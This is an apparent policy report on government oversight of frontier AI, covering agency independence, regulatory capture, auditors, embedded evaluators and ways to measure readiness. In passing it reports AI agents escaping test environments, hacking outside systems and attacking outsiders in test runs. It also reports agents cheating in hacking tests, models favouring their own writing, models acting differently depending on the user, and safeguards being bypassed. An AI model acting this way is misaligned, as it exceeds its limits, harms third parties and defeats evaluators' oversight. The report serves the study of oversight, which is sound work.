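Open models also limit what a government gains by stopping a closed one. On AISI's figures, open models are only about half a year behind closed ones in hacking ability, so an order against a closed model might keep its abilities from most attackers for no longer than that. If an open model can already do the same thing, as Kimi K2.7 could with Amazon's exploit, the order might not delay them at all.

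Governments can effectively stop an open-weight model only before its weights are published. A power to halt only models already in use would come too late, so legislators would have to let officials delay the release of weights while they test the model. The delay would burden researchers and small companies that rely on open models, even when the tests found nothing. A government can impose it only on developers it has authority over, and many of the strongest open models come from China. Other countries can't delay those releases, so they have to use whatever time they have to repair the software that attackers would target.

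## What keeps an oversight agency independent?

If a minister can stop a model only when government testers have found it dangerous, both the minister and the model's developer have a reason to pressure the testers. An agency that is independent of both politicians and industry can report findings that ministers or companies dislike without losing its director, budget or right to publish. The agency also has to be accountable to a legislature, whose members need to know whether it does its job well.

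These aims can conflict. An agency that ministers leave alone may come to rely on companies for information and political support. Legislators can use their control of its budget to demand gentler treatment for a company in their district. A ban on staff with industry ties would exclude most of the people who can test a frontier model. A government that wants to dismiss someone for political reasons can also use those ties as an excuse.

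### The US centre in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the American centre now called CAISSI. The White House removed him four days later, a decision that Transformer links partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns would have had a conflict of interest in testing his former employer's models, but a government can usually manage that conflict by keeping the director out of those tests. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also served as the centre's acting director.

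The centre also became less open. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre still publishes guidance on testing methods, as it did in November.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about this on 30 June, though ABC News dates Congress's questions to August. His letter, reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

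Budd addressed his letter to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, rather than to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. In about April, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

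### Lost independence or more influence?

Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House wants American AI companies to beat foreign rivals, so it has a motive to hide bad results. Informal reporting would make interference hard to detect, because there might be no record of who asked for a change.

Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The June order against Anthropic's models gives this view some support. Transformer attributes the order to a war of influence among people with access to the president, and Fall did not hold technical meetings with Anthropic and officials until the following Monday. A tester in the earlier discussions could have suggested checking whether weaker models could write the same exploit.

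So far, the evidence that the centre has lost independence is stronger than the evidence that it has benefited. It has lost a director and the right to publish its assessments, while the benefits are still only hoped for. The president's request for a larger budget came before the planned move. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change if the assessments stayed private. The more favourable view would become more convincing if the centre resumed publication, or if the White House visibly followed its advice against a company's wishes.

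### AISI's ties to government

Britain's AISI also has close ties to the head of government, but it still publishes. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, had become interim director a year earlier. In Transformer's view, AISI has more influence across its government than the American centre has in its own. Transformer also notes that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre, though the centre may have kept some of its findings secret.

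AISI has published some unwelcome findings. Its reports on the July testing incident embarrassed both Anthropic and AISI. The November letter from de Zoete and Burnikell is weaker evidence of independence, because the prime minister used its warnings to launch his own principles for AI.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations", but AISI keeps much of its work private. Some of that work concerns national security. Companies also give AISI access to their models voluntarily, so it might lose access to a company's next model if it published a harsh report. The companies also decide what to do about AISI's findings. In a June debate recorded in Hansard, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways to bypass the safeguards of the models Fable and Mythos before their launch, including some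 that could reveal instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic released Fable anyway, and the peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay such launches.

AISI's place in government has also become less clear. Its parent department merged with the business and trade department in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026), which could leave AISI in a ministry whose main job is to help companies grow. In September, Koopman reported that parts of the old department still had not been assigned to a new one (*Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026). At the end of November, the AISI web page where de Zoete and Burnikell posted their letter still listed the old department as the institute's parent.

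Members of Parliament have found AISI hard to question. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to AISI's director, committee chair Byrne (2026) complained that the committee's request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. When AISI replied, it proposed a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that public institutions should not work with Parliament in this way. The July incident and the reorganisation were among AISI's reasons to be distracted, but MPs had good reason to ask about both.

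AISI gave evidence alongside senior government officials on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). British civil servants normally speak to committees on behalf of ministers, so an MP who asks AISI's staff whether ministers ignored a warning may get the ministers' answer. The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), argued that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. On that view, AISI needs the freedom to report its evidence but should not make the final decision.

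### Capture and the movement of staff

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company may gain or lose millions from one decision, while each member of the public has only a small stake in it, so the company lobbies harder. This capture can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on companies for information, or hope to work for them, may gradually adopt the companies' view of which risks are tolerable.

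AI agencies are especially exposed to industry influence because only a few companies train frontier models, and people learn most about training and testing these models by working there. According to the America First Policy Institute, most of the American centre's staff are technical experts with experience at frontier companies, research universities and startups. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The institute also wants the centre to be a "front door" through which companies can ask for government help, including deregulation. Staff who spend part of their time helping a company may find it harder to report that its model is dangerous.

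Officials also leave for industry. In 2026 Anthropic gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, who had advised a prime minister on AI and still chaired ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by keeping a person out of certain decisions.

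Research on the "revolving door" between government agencies and private employers gives mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But when Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the US securities regulator, they found signs that those who later joined private law firms had enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. Both effects are plausible in AI. A tester who finds a serious jailbreak looks like a good hire, whereas one who recommends delaying a launch costs a possible employer money. This is a reason to have one group test a model and another decide whether to release it.

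### Rules on shares, jobs and disclosure

Rules on shareholdings address the most obvious conflict of interest. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic, so he no longer profits if the institute treats the company leniently. The sale did not affect any friendships or other investments he may have in the industry. American law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and the America First Policy Institute finds that having to sell shares discourages experts from joining the government. Officials who must sell can apply to defer the capital gains tax, but they still miss any later rise in the shares' value.

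An agency can also bar recruits from testing their former employer's models for a time. Suppose that 12 of an agency's 30 staff arrived within the past year, four from each of three developers. A one-year restriction would exclude four people, or 13 per cent of the staff, from tests of any one developer's models. If all 12 came from the same developer, it would exclude 40 per cent from tests of that developer's models. An agency that recruits from several companies can therefore adopt stricter rules more easily.

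Cooling-off periods often stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues but let them take jobs in the industry. A one-year ban on taking such jobs would be stronger, but a tester on a two-year posting would then spend three years without private-sector pay. The government could pay people during the ban, or apply it only to officials who decide whether a model may be released.

Officials should also have to disclose any job negotiations with a company before they test its model. In 2010 an inspector general found that an American offshore-oil inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. Disclosure lets a manager reassign the official before the test, but does little if the manager has similar ties. Publishing senior officials' interests would let legislators and journalists check for such ties.

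### Legal protections for the agency

Rules for individual officials do not stop a government from putting pressure on the whole agency. These five remedies would have had different effects on the events of 2026.

| Remedy | What it protects | Likely effect on the US centre in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory mandate | The agency's existence and tasks | Small, unless the law also covered its director and publications |
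| Fixed term for the director | The director's job | Might have prevented Burns's removal, if courts upheld it |
| Multi-year funding | The budget, after an unwelcome finding | Small, because nobody cut the budget |
| Duty to publish | Findings that ministers or companies dislike | Would have made the June stop unlawful |
| Home outside the ministry that promotes the industry | The agency's priorities | Uncertain, because the White House was the main source of pressure |

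The American centre has no statute of its own, so an administration can change its tasks or close it without asking Congress. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, wants a statute partly because it fears that a future administration would make the centre work on diversity programmes. Democrats have their own reasons to want the centre protected from the present administration. But Congress can also use a statute to forbid subjects it dislikes, and the think tank wants the statute to ban diversity work explicitly.

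The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June 2026, would write the centre's role into law. A president could not then abolish it by decree, though this alone would not stop him from replacing its director. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre out of the Commerce Department because the department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety.

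The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, is a useful model for making an AI testing agency independent. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, because it might have to criticise the department. It has no power to regulate airlines, but it publishes its findings and recommendations. An AI testing agency could do the same and leave decisions about releases to a regulator or minister.

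Britain has not decided whether to give AISI a statutory mandate. When an MP asked about statutory powers in July 2025, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Byrne in September that the government was keeping all options open. The campaign group ControlAI proposed making AISI an independent regulator under the science department, which would give it authority over companies but keep it under a minister. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discusses giving ministers interim powers before any new regulator exists. That would be quicker, but politicians would make the decisions.

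Fixed terms are a weak protection in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Courts might treat the head of a testing centre with no regulatory powers differently, but a ruling could take years. Britain gives stronger protection to the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. A parliamentary committee can veto both the chair's appointment and dismissal.

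Secure funding does not help an agency if the government chooses a director who opposes its work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025, its acting director declined to request the next payment.

A duty to publish would probably do most to prevent a repeat of June 2026. The American road safety regulator already publishes its crash-test results, as ABC News points out. An AI agency could publish a short assessment of each model at release, hold back details of a vulnerability until the developer fixes it, and send classified results to legislators with security clearance. In Britain, those results could go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which already oversees GCHQ. The agency would also need a legal right to test models, because a company that shares its models voluntarily could avoid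 a bad report by refusing access.

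## Can auditors, industry bodies or other countries supply the missing capacity?

Private auditors, industry bodies and foreign governments can do much of the testing that an oversight agency would otherwise do, but they can't decide which risks the public should accept, or order a company to withdraw a model. A government that relies on them needs enough experts of its own to notice when they do poor work.

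### Licensed private auditors

A government could require AI developers to hire auditors, much as companies already pay accountants to check their financial statements. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the US centre would license and oversee "independent verification organizations" that audit frontier models. Large developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its advice. Transformer reported that the sponsors had not introduced the full bill, and that most Democrats thought its limits on state AI laws were too broad.

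Private auditors could hire more easily than governments because they can pay market salaries, and developers would bear the cost. An auditor's advice can have some value even if the company may ignore it, because a critical report could worry customers, insurers and directors. But this works only if the auditor is willing to write such a report and it reaches those people.

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they audit pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published the results of a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less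 likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

AI auditors might be even more dependent on their clients. If five developers shared three audit firms, each firm would have one or two clients and could lose half or all of its frontier business if one left. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed legal rules that would address part of this problem. Large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient one. Paying evaluators from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would reduce their dependence on clients further.

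Britain could license auditors through an existing body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify firms that meet them. They estimate that the British AI assurance industry employs 12,500 people, more than 100 times AISI's technical staff, though probably few of them can test a frontier model. AISI would also need a wider mandate from ministers.

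Under any of these schemes, the government would still have to write the standards, remove bad auditors and decide what to do about a dangerous model. It would also have to repeat some of the auditors' tests, so it would need its own testers and its own access to the models. The experiment in Gujarat depended on repeat tests of this kind.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that it asks for:

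- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but leaves open turning these measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

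The accord has no penalties or timeline, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. No government body is responsible for checking compliance, so the checking falls to external auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the most worrying risks from the audit, and still claim to have complied.

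Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from rules that favour established auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), which argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, was written by an auditor with the same interest. Both are still right about the gap, because without a minimum standard, companies have the most reason to buy the cheapest audit that counts.

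Internal teams have a different problem, which is that executives may not listen to them. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee of directors is supposed to prevent this by hearing from the internal team and the auditors. It will probably help most at companies whose directors understand the technology and are willing to overrule the chief executive.

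The accord may already have had some effect. Within seven weeks of the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had both brought in outside evaluators and linked the decision to the accord. However, their chief executives had promised on 12 September, before the accord existed, to do this.

### The Super Intelligence Force and a self-regulatory body

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan reports that the Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups but has no budget or statutory authority.

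The four officials do have powers in their own agencies. Ferguson has opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over agents that escaped their test environments. The FTC can legally demand documents, which gives the Force some influence that the accord lacks. But companies may be less candid with the Force while one of its leaders is investigating them.

Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. Federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to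 belong to FINRA, and generally requires the SEC to approve FINRA's rules.

An AI body without a similar law could still write useful standards, and companies would probably know more than officials about how to meet them. But it could not stop non-members from releasing models, and two large companies have already refused to sign the accord. It might also favour standards that its members find easy to meet and smaller competitors find expensive. Officials would need to approve the standards, inspect the body's work and be able to act against companies that did not join.

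The public would also need to see the standards. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models. A private body that followed secret rules would be even harder for outsiders to assess.

### How delegation failed at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. At Boeing, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 employees in this system.

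Boeing's 737 MAX included new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change or did not understand its importance. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

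Boeing's staff were experts, but they worked for the company whose aircraft they were checking. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress made the FAA responsible for approving the people manufacturers choose for this work. It also limited what the FAA can delegate on new, safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind them.

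The internal teams in the White House accord resemble Boeing's inspectors, except that no government office oversees them. AI developers can also change a product faster than Boeing could. Giving a model a new tool or a larger computing budget may make it much more dangerous, even if the model itself stays the same. An AI agency that delegated routine checks would need to know about such changes, and should test the newest and most dangerous abilities itself.

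### Why peer inspection worked better in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry is the best precedent for self-regulation. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared another accident at any plant could lead the government to close all of them. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other companies, and grades the plant from 1 to 5.

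The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant grades from the public, which encourages staff to be candid, but it discusses them at meetings of the industry's chief executives. A company with a poor grade is embarrassed in front of its peers and may pay more for insurance. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules in those years.

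Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the company's directors, and the chief executive and president soon left. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a history of INPO, concluded that its influence depended on the commission's power to punish companies that ignored INPO.

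An AI version of INPO would have two disadvantages. In 1979 most electricity companies were local monopolies, so they could share lessons without losing customers to each other. AI developers compete directly, and an inspection team from a rival might learn how to copy their models. AI also lacks a strong regulator. The nuclear commission could close a plant, whereas the US centre can't order a company to do anything. Self-regulation is therefore more promising as an addition to a capable agency than as a replacement.

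### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. These evaluators can watch a model during training and talk to the people who build it, so they may notice dangers that tests shortly before release would miss.

This could also provide a lot of money quickly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Together that would average at least $400 million a year, which is 40 times the US centre's regular budget and almost five times what the Institute for Progress thinks a well-equipped centre would need.

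Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes another arrangement, with the non-profit METR. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

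On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Since the programme is voluntary, nobody can make OpenAI provide that access.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to think like them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards calling this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators will find it hard to criticise people they go for drinks with on Fridays. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents,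 so keeping them away from staff would make their work worse. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so might be a reasonable compromise.

Amodei says Anthropic could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political considerations to influence these decisions anyway. A government could resolve much of this disagreement by having officials with security clearance read the full report. Anthropic wants to keep some details secret because they would help criminals or competitors, but this does not justify withholding them from an agency that can keep them confidential.

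The evaluators may also not be fully independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with leading developers. Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reports, and no settled way to fund evaluators.

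Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring covers every agent its staff use. Evaluators could look for agents that the monitoring misses, and officials could easily understand the result. A general statement that the company manages its risks well would be much harder to check.

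If evaluators disproved such a claim, the company could still carry on, so a government would need the power to intervene. It would also need to guarantee the evaluators' access in law, because a company could otherwise withdraw that access just when the findings became serious.

### Sharing between governments

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In principle, members can divide up the work of developing tests and use each other's results. AISI's Inspect software makes this easier.

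In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so a government can't rely on another's score without knowing how the testers got it. Later exercises tested models and agents in several languages, which is a good use of a network because safeguards that work in English may fail in Korean or Swahili, and no single institute has speakers of every language.

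The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Transformer notes that they have an agreement to share research and testing. Despite this agreement, the White House interrupted AISI's access in September 2026. If many countries depended on AISI for information about American models, they could all lose it at once.

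Sharing capacity is most attractive to middle powers, countries with money and expertise but no leading developer. Canada's institute costs about US$7 million a year. Twelve countries contributing that much each could fund a joint centre with an $84 million budget, the Institute for Progress's figure for a well-equipped one. The centre could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it would need the developers' agreement or legal leverage to test closed ones.

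The EU's leverage comes from its market, since developers that sell models there must accept the AI Office's right to evaluate them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is a smaller step. It requires developers of the largest models to assess their risks and submit the results to the government, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), too small to influence a frontier developer. A group of middle powers could require a joint test before a model goes on sale in any of their countries. Developers might respond by launching there late, so the group's combined market would have to be large enough to deter them from waiting.

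Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker in technical work between countries, such as developing methods for verifying AI systems, because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Each government would still have to work out what a joint finding meant for its own hospitals and power grid, deal with incidents at home, and decide whether to restrict a model.

### Could AI tools let a small agency do more?

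AI can already do some routine testing work. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model holds conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 scenarios, which produced far more conversations than a small team could write by hand. AISI's automated search for jailbreaks is stronger evidence, because it worked even on well-defended systems.

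AI could save even more time when testers read transcripts. In AISI's July 2026 test, agents attacked outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. If an expert needed four hours to read each transcript, reading all 122 would take about 12 weeks. Reading only the 12 that an AI tool picked out as most suspicious would take just over a week. But a tool that missed one in five of the runs with attacks would have missed two, so people would also need to read a random sample of the other transcripts.

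AI systems used as testers may also share the weaknesses of the models they test. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to score it higher than other text. AI agents have cheated in AISI's hacking tests, so an agency can't assume that an agent will check another one honestly.

Models also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but this no longer happens with newer models. AI tools could help testers by imitating thousands of ordinary users, although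 testers would still have to guess which kinds to imitate.

The best AI tools come from the companies the agency oversees. A developer could see what officials were asking its model, and an order like the one against Fable could switch off the agency's own assistant. The agency can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But open models are several months behind the best closed ones, so the assistant would usually be weaker than the model it was helping to test.

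## How can anyone tell whether a government is ready?

Making a government's agencies do the work under test conditions is a better way to find out whether it is ready than counting its experts, computers and laws. Counting is easier, but a government can have all three and still fail to notice a dangerous model. The UK, the US and the EU have not published results from a full set of such tests, although events in 2026 provide some evidence of how ready they are.

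### What people can measure

Inputs are what a government puts into oversight, such as staff, money, computers and legal powers. They are easy to count because governments announce them. For example, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Readers can't tell from that figure how much will go to testing, or whether the testers will finish before the next model comes out.

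Performance is what an agency does with its inputs. Useful measures include the share of new models it tests before release and the time between receiving an incident report and warning the people at risk. For most of these measures, only the agency and the developers have the records. Terms such as "tested" also need definitions, because an agency could otherwise spend one afternoon with a model and claim to have tested it.

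An agency can have a large staff and still perform poorly. In 2015, American airports had tens of thousands of security screeners, but undercover government investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past them in 67 of 70 attempts.

Results are the harms that oversight prevents. These matter most, but nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen, and disasters are too rare to allow useful comparisons. Suppose a country with poor oversight has a 5 per cent chance of an AI disaster each year, and good oversight would halve that. Its chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years would be about 60 per cent with poor oversight and 78 per cent with good oversight, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence that its oversight was good.

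Counts of smaller harms can also mislead. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript Byrne published. There may have been more attacks, but victims may also have become better at recognising AI or more willing to report attacks. An agency that improved its reporting system could receive more reports and look as if it were failing.

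Fines are also a poor measure of readiness. Christoph points out that the European Commission's first cases against large online platforms under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year, but platforms that had treated the rules as a formality began to take them more seriously.

### How other fields assess regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) has assessed medicines regulators since 1997. Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues (2020), in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool*, describe its current method. Assessors look at the national system as a whole and at eight functions, such as approving products, inspecting factories and watching for side effects. They rate 268 detailed items, some on inputs and others on processes and outputs, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". The ratings put a regulator at one of four maturity levels:

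- Level 1: some elements of a regulatory system exist.
- Level 2: the system is still developing and performs essential functions only partially.
- Level 3: the system is stable and works well, which is WHO's target for most countries.
- Level 4: the system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving.

A regulator's overall level is that of its weakest function. A regulator at level 2 for inspections and level 3 for everything else is rated level 2 overall, so a country can't make up for poor factory inspections with excellent paperwork.

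The regulator first assesses itself, then an international team checks its work and agrees on a plan to fix the weaknesses. The team can also watch the regulator's staff inspect a factory. WHO (2023) provides for follow-up visits, repeat assessments, conflict-of-interest rules for assessors, and appeals. In 2020, Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues put only 50 of 194 countries at level 3 or 4, although they had to estimate many of the levels from older assessments.

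A country's drug companies can lose sales if its regulator is assessed poorly. According to WHO's *Regulatory Agencies*, a manufacturer can apply for WHO's approval of a vaccine (prequalification) only if WHO considers its national regulator "functional" or lists it at level 3 or above. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, requires that approval. South African companies could start applying when their regulator reached level 3 for vaccines, according to Devex's *What South Africa's new vaccine regulatory status means*. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator. A rule that held back stronger AI models until governments were ready would give AI developers a similar reason, though it would also tempt them to lobby for a lenient assessment.

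The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors check whether a country has put eight elements of safety oversight into practice (see ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*). The first five are mainly inputs: aviation law, detailed regulations, an organisation to apply them, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three are licensing, surveillance and fixing safety problems, which show whether the inputs work. ICAO gives each country a percentage score, and the world averages in 2023 were 65.2 per cent for oversight of airports and 65.6 per cent for air navigation, according to *USOAP Insight* (2024). The programme is over 25 years old, and ICAO has monitored countries continuously for the past decade, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous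 Monitoring Approach*.

ICAO responds to serious failings by issuing a "significant safety concern", which it makes public if the country doesn't fix the problem quickly. When ICAO published its 2024 figures, six countries had nine unresolved concerns between them. ICAO can't ground an airline, but other governments act on its warnings. In 2015 it raised a concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States barred them from opening new routes to the country. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the American restriction lasted until 2025.

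The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews nuclear regulators only when a country invites it. The regulator assesses itself, then experts from other countries spend about two weeks interviewing staff, watching inspections and comparing what they find with IAEA standards. They make recommendations but give no score, and usually return a few years later to check on progress. EU law requires member states to invite such a review at least every ten years. A poor report brings embarrassment and political pressure, but no automatic penalty.

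Japan's experience shows how little that pressure can achieve. In 2007 an IAEA team praised the country's legal framework but recommended clarifying how its nuclear regulator shared responsibilities with a second safety body. The regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. The IAEA team had not found this larger problem during its two-week visit, and it couldn't make Japan change anything.

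### What COVID-19 did to the preparedness scores

In October 2019, two American organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain second with 77.9. Both soon had far higher death rates from COVID-19 than New Zealand, which had come 35th with 54.

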